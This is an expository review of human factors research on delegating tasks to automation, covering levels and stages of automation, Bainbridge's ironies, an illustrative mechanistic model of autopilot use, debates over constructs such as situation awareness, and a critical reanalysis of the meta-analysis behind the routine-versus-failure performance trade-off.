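# Mechanistic models of human delegation to automation

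## Basic terms for handing tasks to machines

Delegation to automation means handing all or part of a task to a machine while keeping some responsibility for the result. Pilots delegate when they engage an autopilot, and factory operators delegate when they let a control loop hold a temperature. Most research on the subject comes from human factors, a field that draws on psychology and engineering to study how people work with technical systems. Its researchers long treated delegation as a matter of sorting tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better, and designers assigned tasks accordingly. Most later work starts from the observation that a task rarely has to go entirely to one or the other.

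An air traffic controller keeps the aircraft in a block of airspace apart, and a "conflict" is a prediction that two of them will come closer than the rules allow. Suppose two airliners at the same altitude will pass too close in eight minutes. A computer aid could highlight the pair on the radar display and leave the controller to find a solution. It could also display a solution, such as a ten-degree right turn for one aircraft, which the controller may use or ignore. It could show the same turn with a thirty-second countdown, then transmit it to the cockpit unless the controller presses a veto key. Or it could transmit the turn without giving the controller a chance to veto it.

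The task is the same in all four versions, and the software that detects the conflict could be too. The versions differ in their arrangement, which is how the work is divided between person and machine: who does what, in what order, and who can override whom. The example is close to real plans. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system planned for the agency's control centre in Maastricht, where the existing aids only detect conflicts. The new system would display the conflict-free solutions, propose the best one and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry out solutions alone. SESAR JU, the partnership that coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management, sets dates for the whole continent in its *Automation roadmap*. By 2035, controllers are to evaluate and improve solutions that the automation has calculated, and they will still have the final say.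 By 2045, the system is to run by itself under human supervision in some phases of flight.

Reliance is behaviour in which a person lets the machine's output or action stand, and it looks different in each version. With the highlighting aid, a controller relies by not searching the rest of the display for conflicts the aid has missed. With the advisory aid, relying means issuing the displayed turn. With the countdown, it means doing nothing for thirty seconds, so a controller who has checked the turn and approves of it leaves the same record as one who was looking elsewhere. Observers can easily count cases of reliance, but they have to infer what produced them.

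*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. In a case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the benefits the mills had hoped for.

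Both definitions depend on the word "should". If an aid is right 999 times in 1,000 and a controller accepts the one turn it gets wrong, the controller has had bad luck but has not obviously misused the aid. Calling reliance misuse requires a standard for how much reliance the situation warranted, and the machine's error alone does not provide one.

Disuse can be reasonable in the same way. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it, and they blame designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, or how often the dangerous event occurs. Suppose one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is heading for a conflict, and the aid flags 99% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of safe pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs, it flags 99 of the 100 real conflicts and 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. About ten in eleven alerts are then false, even though the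 aid classifies 99% of pairs correctly. A controller who starts to ignore the alerts has correctly learned that most are false, but may then miss a real conflict.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse to poor decisions about when to rely on automation. For example, operators may not recognise that they can choose between the machine and another method, or they may misjudge how useful each would be. This account fits a pilot deciding whether to engage an autopilot. But Parasuraman and Riley also count failures of monitoring as misuse, and it is less clear that those failures involve a decision.

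### Stages and levels

The usual way to describe arrangements began under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people might control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers of the time could run short stretches of such work but could not be left with the whole job. A person would therefore supervise, which meant giving the computer instructions, watching it work and stepping in where necessary. Such supervision can leave the computer with more authority or less, and Sheridan and Verplank's scale of levels expresses how much. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a ten-level version, which looks like this when applied to the conflict aid:

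| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Displays all the available solutions |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Displays a single solution |
| 5 | Carries out that solution if the controller approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the controller vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the controller |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the controller only on request |
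| 9 | Carries it out and informs the controller only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the controller |

The advisory aid is at level 4, the countdown at level 6, and the aid that acts alone at level 7 or above. No level fits the highlighting aid well. It offers no solutions, so it is at level 1, the same as having no aid, even though it has taken over the tedious job of comparing every aircraft with every other.

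The National Research Council kept the ten levels for decisions and gave information a separate scale, because a machine can process information extensively without deciding anything. For example, it can filter out irrelevant aircraft, calculate a time to contact from positions, headings and speeds, or attach a confidence estimate to the result. The council also treated carrying out an action separately. At the lower levels, the controller can do this by speaking the instruction over the radio or by sending the computer's version with a single input.

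*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages, each of which a designer can automate to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is acquiring information, which for the conflict aid means collecting radar tracks and flight plans. The second is analysing that information, which the aid does by projecting the two flight paths forward and calculating how close they will come. The third is selecting an action, where a person or machine chooses which aircraft to turn and which way. The fourth is carrying out the action by getting the instruction to the cockpit. All four aids do most of the first two stages. They differ at the third, where the highlighting aid does nothing and the advisory aid proposes an action, and at the fourth, which the countdown aid performs unless vetoed.

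The stage of a task that is automated is separate from the level of automation at that stage. A pilot who dials in a heading and lets the autopilot hold it has kept the selection and delegated the execution, whereas a controller who reads out a turn from the screen has done nearly the reverse. It is hard to say which of them has delegated more, because there is no obvious way to weigh a little more automation at one stage against a little more at another. Later researchers have often combined stage and level into one ranking, the degree of automation. The National Research Council had been more careful, describing its scales as qualitative and not meant even as ordinal measures.

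The taxonomy is also primarily a vocabulary and only secondarily, if at all, a theory. Parasuraman and colleagues meant it as a guide for designers, who should choose a level for each stage mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. To follow this advice, a designer must already know how each arrangement affects people. The National Research Council offered a similar rule of thumb, that uncertain and risky decisions belong at lower levels of automation. A computer may decide to pass an aircraft to the next controller, because the results are predictable. An instruction to a cockpit is riskier, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

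A level of automation describes how one task is done, and a job contains many tasks. Between the 2035 and 2045 stages of its plan, SESAR JU foresees a supervisor role in which the air traffic controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide and which to guide by hand. The controller then works at two levels at once, and may face a conflict between an aircraft guided by the automation and one guided by hand.

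Four further terms describe the state of the person. Trust, as Lee and See define it, is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the machine. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. All four are harder to observe than reliance, and they don't necessarily change with it. For example, an air traffic controller with fifteen aircraft on the screen may distrust the aid but follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else.

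### The work that automation leaves behind

Scales of automation describe what the machine takes over, while *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what is left to the human operator. The paper is mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators monitor the automatic system and take over when it cannot cope.

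Operators find it harder to take over from a machine once they have stopped practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to be called on when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge adds that they may not know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator summoned by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Similarly, an air traffic controller who has been resolving conflicts all morning knows which aircraft are climbing and what each pilot expects to do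 next, while one who has watched a computer resolve them may have to work this out from the screen.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, held that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A worse problem is that no person can check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer got the job for deciding faster than a person and taking more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, even though the designer had already found human judgement inadequate for the task. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The National Research Council later put the detection of unexpected,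 infrequent events first on its list of controllers' weak points, and counted creative problem solving among their strengths. Supervising a system that works alone relies heavily on detecting such events and gives controllers no use for creative problem solving until something breaks.

The better the automation, the less practice its operators get, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training. In her five-page paper, she argues from other people's studies and from cases she knew, including a plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. She does not measure how large any of these effects is, and the evidence she cites is mixed. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots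 using an autopilot reported less planning when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal and more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Automation apparently removed the need to think in the first case and freed their attention in the second.

Many more studies have since compared different arrangements. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored a range of levels in a dynamic control task. Researchers at the time hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and so better prepared to step in. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared people resolving conflicts by hand, people working interactively with an algorithm, and the algorithm working alone, at then-current traffic levels and at two and three times those levels. The automation brought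 significant safety benefits. More recently, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Einsatz könnte Flugsicherung effizienter machen* (2026) on simulations in which human controllers shared the work with a digital controller developed by the German Aerospace Center. They handled up to 25% more traffic than the permitted maximum. This is a best case from a simulator, and it has several possible explanations. The digital controller may have found better solutions, or it may have left the people enough spare attention to find their own. What would happen if the digital controller failed depends on which explanation is right.

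Researchers have a common account of such results. Christopher Wickens, writing in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describes it as linking the degree of automation to performance in routine conditions, performance after a failure, situation awareness and workload. He calls this model "elegant, but perhaps overly simplified". Jamieson and Skraaning are more critical. Replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, they agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions frustratingly fail to match what happens in real life.

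Why do results differ between arrangements when the task stays the same? Does the field have a theory that explains the differences, or mainly a good set of names for them?

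## What a mechanistic model adds to a record of outcomes

Suppose two pilots, Ana and Ben, each fly many short stretches between course changes, and each engages the autopilot on 60% of them. Ana would use it more, but her aircraft's old interface makes it fiddly to set up. Ben's interface is quick, but he doesn't much trust the autopilot. An outcome study records results without modelling the process behind them, so it would show 60% for both pilots.

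A verbal theory goes further than a record of outcomes. It usually consists of boxes joined by arrows, in this case arrows from "set-up effort" and "trust" to "reliance". A reader can infer that a faster interface should raise reliance and that a visible mistake by the autopilot should lower it. But the arrows are the same for both pilots and don't show how large each effect is, so an airline that can afford only one improvement can't use them to decide whether to buy new interfaces.

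A mechanistic model needs variables and a rule. In a simple invented one, T is the length of a stretch in minutes, c is the effort of setting up the autopilot, p is the pilot's estimate of the chance that the autopilot will make an error on that stretch, and L is the cost of such an error. Both c and L are in minutes of flying by hand, so that everything has the same unit. The pilot engages the autopilot when

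T > c + pL

or in words, when the hand-flying it saves is worth more than the bother of setting it up plus the expected cost of an error. Suppose stretches are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 10 minutes, and an error costs as much as 100 minutes of hand-flying. For Ana, c is 3.5 and p is 0.5%. For Ben, c is 0.5 and p is 3.5%. The right-hand side comes to 4 for both of them, so each engages the autopilot on stretches longer than four minutes, which make up 60% of the total. They even use it on the same stretches.

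If engineers halve the set-up effort on both aircraft, Ana's threshold falls to 2.25 minutes and Ben's only to 3.75. If instead each pilot sees the autopilot drift off course and doubles p as a result, Ana's threshold rises to 4.5 minutes and Ben's to 7.5.

| | Share of stretches now | With half the set-up effort | After a visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (slow interface) | 60% | 77.5% | 55% |
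| Ben (limited trust) | 60% | 62.5% | 25% |

The last column depends on the assumption that an error doubles p. If an error instead added one percentage point to each pilot's estimate, both would drop to 50%, and the error would not distinguish them. "Ben has limited trust" is therefore not a mechanism until it includes a rule for how trust changes with experience, and different rules give different forecasts. The number p also captures only part of trust, which Lee and See treat as an attitude and not just an estimate of risk.

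*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the general form of such a model, which computer scientists call a finite automaton. It has sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, and rules for the next state and the next output. For Ana, the inputs are the length of the stretch and any errors she sees, the internal state is p, and the output is whether she engages the autopilot. Hollnagel and Dekker offer this as a description of machines, and think human factors went wrong by describing people in the same way.

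### The case that the theory is inadequate

Critics have made many complaints about the field's constructs, which are quantities such as workload that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from measurements. The following complaint matters most for delegation.

1. Designers need predictions about arrangements that nobody has tried.
2. Such predictions require a model of the process that produces behaviour.
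3. The field's main constructs name results and not processes.
4. So the field's theory falls short of what designers need.

Designers clearly need such predictions. With only five levels of automation at each of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described, a single task could be arranged in 625 ways, and a simulator study can compare only a handful. Price pointed out in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed large quantities of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote. Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote this passage, think events have proved Price right. While developing ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to ask whether operators should deal with many automated agents, each responsible for a component or sub-system, or with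 a single agent placed between the operators and the others. They also had to ask whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle the exchanges with an agent. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation.

Prediction does not always require a model of the process. If researchers know how often pilots use an autopilot that takes 20 seconds to set up and one that takes 40, they can make a reasonable guess about one that takes 30 without knowing why the rates differ. In *Ergonomics and human factors*, De Winter and Eisma (2025) go much further, suggesting that AI can now turn large amounts of data into predictors of performance without explanatory constructs. As a demonstration, they gave a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, images of nine instrument dials from Grether's 1949 study. They prompted it to score each dial on eight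 statements, some about subjective qualities such as visual appeal. The scores correlated strongly with the error rates and reading times Grether had measured in 176 people.

This result is striking, but it covers only nine dials, and Grether's findings had been in print for more than 75 years, so they may have been in Gemini's training data. More fundamentally, Ana's and Ben's records on their present aircraft are identical, so any method that learns only from those records must make the same forecast for both pilots, however many flights the records cover. That forecast will be wrong about at least one of them when the interface changes. A designer needs a model of the process when the new arrangement changes something that did not vary in the data, as when air traffic controllers move from taking a computer's advice to supervising a computer that acts alone.

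### Folk models

The claim that the main constructs are names for results has caused the longest dispute, which began over the division of labour. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized lists like Fitts's, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at". The "abracadabra" mocked the model of stages and levels. They argued that such lists treat automation as substituting machines for people, when it changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how to make people and machines get along together.

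Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised constructs such as complacency, their main example, as "folk models". They took the term from the philosopher Stephen Stich and used it for common-sense explanations that pass for scientific ones. When a crew fails to notice that the automation has gone wrong, an investigator may say they were complacent, but this only relabels the failure without breaking it down into anything more specific that a researcher could measure. Dekker and Hollnagel added that nobody can falsify such explanations, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise the resulting circular argument, in which a lack of situation awareness explains the error and the error is the evidence for that lack. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to put less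 weight on inferred states of mind and study the characteristics of performance instead.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three of the constructs: situation awareness, workload and trust. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, supplemented by computational modelling. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

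Explaining an accident by lost awareness is circular if the investigator infers the lost awareness from the accident itself. An experimenter can avoid this by pausing a simulation before anything has gone wrong and asking the pilot where the other aircraft are. If enough pilots answer well and then perform badly, that is evidence against the theory. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument on circularity, at least for constructs as careful experimenters use them. The charge of relabelling is harder to answer, because measuring a state and showing that it correlates with good performance does not explain what produces the state or how it produces the performance.

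Much of the debate between the two sides has since been about correlations. De Winter and Eisma (2024) argued in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that workload and situation awareness lack internal consistency and predict little. Textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, but the most popular measure of workload, the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, has six items, of which three cover demands, one effort and one performance. Other measures, such as reaction times and physiological indices, agree only weakly with one another.

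Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, replied that the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They cited Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of the studies with objective measures, 89% found that situation awareness predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46. De Winter and Eisma prefer a figure of 0.26, from a meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues. Endsley and Sasangohar object that this estimate does not account for which aspects of awareness should, in theory, affect which aspects of performance.

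The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, which is about 21% on Endsley's figure and 7% on Bakdash's. This difference matters to anyone who wants to select or train operators, but neither figure is much evidence about whether awareness is a process. De Winter and Eisma add that self-report measures of nearly anything correlate between 0.2 and 0.5 with performance, so a correlation in that range is weak evidence that a questionnaire measures one particular state of mind.

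De Winter's own solution, in his lectures on workload, is to equate the construct with whatever the experimenter measured. In a suitably designed experiment, for example, wider pupils are higher workload by definition. This is honest, but it gives no basis for applying a finding from an experiment that measured pupils to one that used a questionnaire.

The claim that the constructs name results fits complacency best, because complacency means monitoring less than one should, so its definition already includes the shortfall in performance. The claim fits trust badly, because trust is an attitude that exists before the behaviour and may not lead to it. Situation awareness is in between, and Carsten and Vanderhaegen ask whether the term describes a process or its product.

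### The same thing under several names

A construct can also fail because it duplicates another. The habit of treating two highly correlated quantities as different things when they are really one is called construct proliferation. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016) encountered it in *Psychological constructs in driving automation* when they tried to improve a box-and-arrow model of drivers in automated cars, which Stanton and Young had published in 2000. The original diagram joined eight constructs with lines but didn't show whether each line stood for a cause or a correlation, or whether the relationship was positive or negative.

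Heikoop and colleagues tried to supply the missing directions and signs by counting causal claims in published articles. They searched for 15 constructs in pairs and found 43 articles that linked at least two of them. The articles largely agreed on some links. Thirteen claimed that workload increases attention, and one claimed that it decreases attention. They disagreed about the effects of feedback from the automation. Three claimed that it raises workload and four that it lowers workload, while two claimed that it raises situation awareness and two that it lowers it. Heikoop and colleagues suggest that the sign depends on the quality of the feedback. If so, "feedback" is too coarse a variable for a model, and counting more articles won't settle its sign.

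Heikoop and colleagues also had to decide which terms meant the same thing. They grouped "driver workload", "cognitive load", "overload" and "underload" under mental workload, which seems fair, but they also included "working memory" and "decision making", which psychologists usually treat as separate from workload. They put "reliance" under complacency, although a driver can have good reasons to rely on automation. Reducing the number of constructs by hand can therefore merge concepts that a theory of delegation has to keep separate. The finished model has nine constructs and signed arrows, but Heikoop and colleagues did not test it, and they left out performance. They describe the model as a consensus and say that consensus does not imply truth.

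A better test of whether two constructs are distinct is to measure each in several ways. Suppose researchers assess both situation awareness and distraction with a questionnaire and an eye tracker. If the constructs are distinct, the two measures of awareness should correlate more strongly with each other than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires correlate more strongly, they probably both reflect how people answer questionnaires, or a single underlying state. De Winter and Eisma call for this sort of study to find out how far "low situation awareness" differs from "being distracted" or "believing one could have done a better job".

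Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, is more relaxed about definitions and sees benefits in having several, for trust as well as for automation failure. This does little harm to a model with explicit rules. In Ana's rule, p means an estimated chance of error, however others define trust. The danger is that a researcher will use a finding about one kind of trust in a model of another kind because both are called trust.

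### Whether complex work can be predicted

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that better definitions would help. In their view, complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, because their behaviour emerges from the interaction of their parts and cannot be deduced from general laws and data about individuals. They prefer to work inductively, building prototypes, testing them with real operators in realistic settings and drawing design principles from the results. Their distrust of existing models comes from twenty years of simulator studies of this kind. One of these studies, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), did not find the trade-off that the leading account predicts. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues deny that the study properly tested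 that prediction.

They also report that practitioners have tried levels of automation and given up on them. Several airlines started with policies that ranked flight-deck automation in a rigid hierarchy, but later dropped the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off independently, in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept of levels useful, and nobody did.

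These episodes are evidence against ranking arrangements, but not against a model of how a pilot decides which functions to switch on, which doesn't need a ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning's diagnosis is also somewhat inconsistent. They suspect that the field's predictions fail because of "faulty concepts", a phrase they borrow from Jordan (1963). If so, better concepts might lead to better predictions, but if complex work is unpredictable in principle, no concepts will help and it is odd to blame the existing ones.

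Induction also relies on prediction. Drawing a design principle from a prototype means predicting that the next plant will resemble the prototype in the ways that matter. An airline that put a faster interface in Ana's aircraft would see her use of the autopilot jump and might conclude that faster interfaces increase use, but that conclusion would not hold for Ben.

Hollnagel and Dekker's work contains a stronger objection. They distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it, and hold that systems function largely because people adjust what they do to cover the difference. One of their examples is Cook and Woods's study of anaesthetic teams given a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams went through an elaborate routine before each operation, assigning labels, zeroing sensors and choosing which channels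 would appear in a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the system showed it only if somebody set it up.

A model of monitoring that treated the supplied display as fixed would have mispredicted what these teams did, however precise its rules, because the teams were rearranging the display. A modeller could add reconfiguring the screen to the list of available actions, but only after somebody had watched a team do it. Modellers therefore depend on field observation to learn what people might do, which is a good reason to do both kinds of research rather than stop modelling.

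Simulation partly answers the worry about emergence. A researcher writes rules for the operator and the machine, then runs them together to see the result instead of having to deduce it, though the result still depends on those rules. A doctoral thesis on remotely supervised ships, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), recommends this approach for questions that would be too dangerous or expensive to study at sea. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation model of trust and criticizes much earlier research for treating trust as static and as running in only one direction. In a simulation, trust can affect what an operator does, which affects what the operator sees of the machine, which changes trust again.

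### Choosing between models

Alex Kirlik had a formal model of delegation by the early 1990s, although Luke Strickland and colleagues still remarked, decades later, that research on automation had relied on verbal theories. The argument from the constructs therefore shows only that the constructs alone are not an adequate theory, and leaves open whether the formal models are.

*Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2023) proposed criteria for evaluating models and applied them to models of trust in automation. The criteria include how easily researchers can test a model, how well it agrees with evidence, how well it predicts and how much it explains. No type of model did well on every criterion. Conceptual models, which consist of boxes and arrows, were good at identifying possible causes, but they scored poorly on testability and agreement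 with evidence because the boxes were difficult to turn into measurable quantities. Computational models were easier to test and predicted better, but each covered only some of the causes and explained less.

Ana's rule involves the same trade-off. It gives exact percentages but leaves out fatigue, company policy and the captain in the next seat. Adding a box for each would make the diagram more complete without improving the percentages. For a designer choosing between arrangements, a tested model that leaves things out is more useful than one that includes everything but can't be proved wrong.

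The usual check is fit, or how closely a model can reproduce the data. Since real pilots are not perfectly consistent, a modeller would first let Ana's rule give probabilities:

Probability of engaging = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − c − pL)/s))

Here s stands for how erratic the pilot is. With a threshold of four minutes and s equal to 1, the probability is 50% for a four-minute stretch and 88% for a six-minute one. The modeller then searches for the values of c, p and s that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the recorded choices at those values is the model's maximum likelihood.

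A good fit alone is easy to achieve. A model with one adjustable number for every recorded choice would fit perfectly but predict nothing, so statisticians penalise complexity. One common measure, the Akaike information criterion, is 2k − 2 ln(maximum likelihood), where k is the number of adjustable quantities. Lower scores are better.

A more direct check is to predict data that were not used to fit the model. If the researcher holds out a random tenth of Ana's flights on the old interface, the model only has to predict her behaviour under conditions it was fitted to. Designers want to forecast her behaviour on a new interface, and testing that requires holding out all her flights on the new interface.

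Before interpreting the fitted values, a researcher should also test parameter recovery by choosing values for c, p and s, generating artificial choices from them, fitting the model to those choices and checking whether the original values come back. Ana's model fails this test when there is a single interface and her trust is steady. Only the sum of c and pL affects her choices, so a set-up effort of 3.5 minutes and an expected loss from error of 0.5 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2. Recording ten times as many flights would not separate the two values, but changing the set-up effort would. If halving it cuts her threshold from 4 minutes to 2.25, the 1.75-minute drop must be half of c, so c was 3.5 and pL was 0.5.

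The most awkward problem is mimicry, where different mechanisms produce the same data. Suppose a third pilot, Carla, doesn't weigh costs as Ana and Ben do. She always engages the autopilot on stretches longer than four minutes because her instructor once told her to, and her record matches theirs. A model of her habit has one fewer adjustable parameter than a model of weighing costs, so the Akaike criterion would rank the habit model higher for all three pilots, even though it is wrong for Ana and Ben.

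Researchers can find out how serious the problem is by generating artificial data from each model, fitting all the models to each dataset and counting how often the model that generated the data fits it best. If it seldom does, they need a situation in which the models predict different behavior. With a faster interface, Ana's share is 77.5% and Carla's stays at 60%, so the two can be told apart. Ben's share is 62.5%, which is hard to distinguish from Carla's because over 400 stretches chance alone typically moves the share by about 2.4 percentage points. Letting Ben and Carla see the autopilot make a mistake would be a better way to tell them apart.

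## Degree of automation and the trade-off between routine and failure performance

The account that Christopher Wickens found elegant but perhaps too simple predicts how people will perform from a single property of an arrangement, its degree of automation, the ranking that combines stages with levels. Other things being equal, one arrangement has a higher degree of automation than another if it has:

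- a higher level of automation at the same stage,
- the same level of automation at a later stage, or
- higher levels of automation at more stages.

The air traffic control aid with a veto countdown therefore has a higher degree of automation than the advisory aid, which has a higher degree than the aid that only highlights conflicts.

These postulates can't rank every pair of aids. Suppose one aid removes all the aircraft it considers safe from the display, but leaves the controller to think of a solution. Another leaves the display unchanged, but lists five possible turns for any two aircraft the controller selects. The filtering aid has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and the listing aid has a lower level at a later stage. Ranking them would require knowing how much a change in level counts relative to a change in stage, and nobody has measured that.

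Five levels of automation at each of four stages allow 625 arrangements, which form 195,000 pairs. One arrangement has at least as much automation as the other at every stage in only 50,000 of these pairs, about a quarter. The postulate about later stages ranks some of the remaining pairs, but many, like the filtering aid and the listing aid, remain unranked.

The model's main prediction is a trade-off between routine and failure performance. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce the person's workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails, supposedly because the person has lost situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

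The shape of the trade-off matters as much to a designer as its direction. If performance after a failure holds steady up to a high degree of automation and then collapses, the designer can automate almost to that point without making it worse, but if it declines steadily, every increase in automation reduces it.

### Eighteen experiments reduced to ranks

Wickens and colleagues base their claim about this effect on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three members of the group published with another researcher in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and air traffic control.

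A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, such as how many seconds faster people responded. The original reports seldom gave these, so the four researchers used ranks. They numbered the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the conditions by outcome, giving tied ranks to those that did not differ significantly. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

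Suppose an experiment compares controllers resolving conflicts by hand, with an advisory aid, and with an aid that acts alone. They do significantly better with the aid that acts alone than in the other two conditions, which don't differ significantly from each other. Two of the three pairs of conditions are then in the predicted order and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the improvement was one second or one minute. A small experiment that misses a real effect gets a tau of 0, the same as an experiment with no effect to find, and small experiments count as much in the average as large ones.

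The researchers averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The last two columns below are recalculated from their t statistics.

| Outcome as degree rises | Experiments | Average tau | t | Printed p | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 4.027 | .0005 | <.001 | .001 |
| Manual performance after failure | 9 | −.337 | −2.176 | .031 | .031 | .061 |
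| Workload | 12 | −.242 | −1.284 | .056 | .113 | .226 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | −1.809 | .049 | .050 | .101 |

The p value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the degree of automation made no difference. A one-tailed test counts only extremes in the predicted direction, which halves the p value. That is defensible when researchers have committed to a direction, but it is lenient here because some earlier work had suggested that intermediate degrees were best. On two-tailed tests, only the improvement in routine performance passes the usual 5% threshold. The critical values printed beside the results are even more lenient, because they are for one-tailed tests with a 10% threshold.

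Workload fell with higher degrees of automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. The printed p value for workload is half the correct one-tailed value, possibly because somebody halved it twice. The p value for awareness is .0503 before rounding, just above the 5% threshold.

The result for routine performance is strong but unsurprising, since designers build automation to improve routine performance. The distinctive prediction is that performance after a failure gets worse as the degree of automation increases. This happened in five of the nine experiments that provide evidence on it, while performance improved in one and showed little or no relation to degree in three.

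The four researchers also proposed that most of the harm occurs when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. Across the experiments with conditions on both sides of this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −.90, but only two of these six experiments had measured manual performance after a failure. One, with a tau of −.82, was reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The same three researchers ran the other, which had a tau of −1. The boundary is therefore a hypothesis from one research group's experiments, and the four researchers found it by searching the data for moderating factors. In the experiment with a tau of −1, awareness did not differ significantly between degrees of automation, which doesn't fit well with the idea that lost awareness causes the harm.

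### A test with nuclear operators

David Kaber, who had helped develop levels of automation, published a critique of them in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber acknowledged that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, but wanted to refine the models rather than abandon them. Kaber considered them useful and thought designers had nothing better. In an early reply, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying or elaborating the trade-off model could address some of these concerns.

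Kaber had also cited the levels of driving automation adopted by SAE, an engineering standards body, as evidence that such schemes are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that SAE's levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the car's motion.

They also objected that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one of these four, got worse in one and did not change significantly in two. This is a good reason not to simply apply the average to professionals, but it is weak evidence that professionals are different. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three per condition, so a tau of 0 may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a change.

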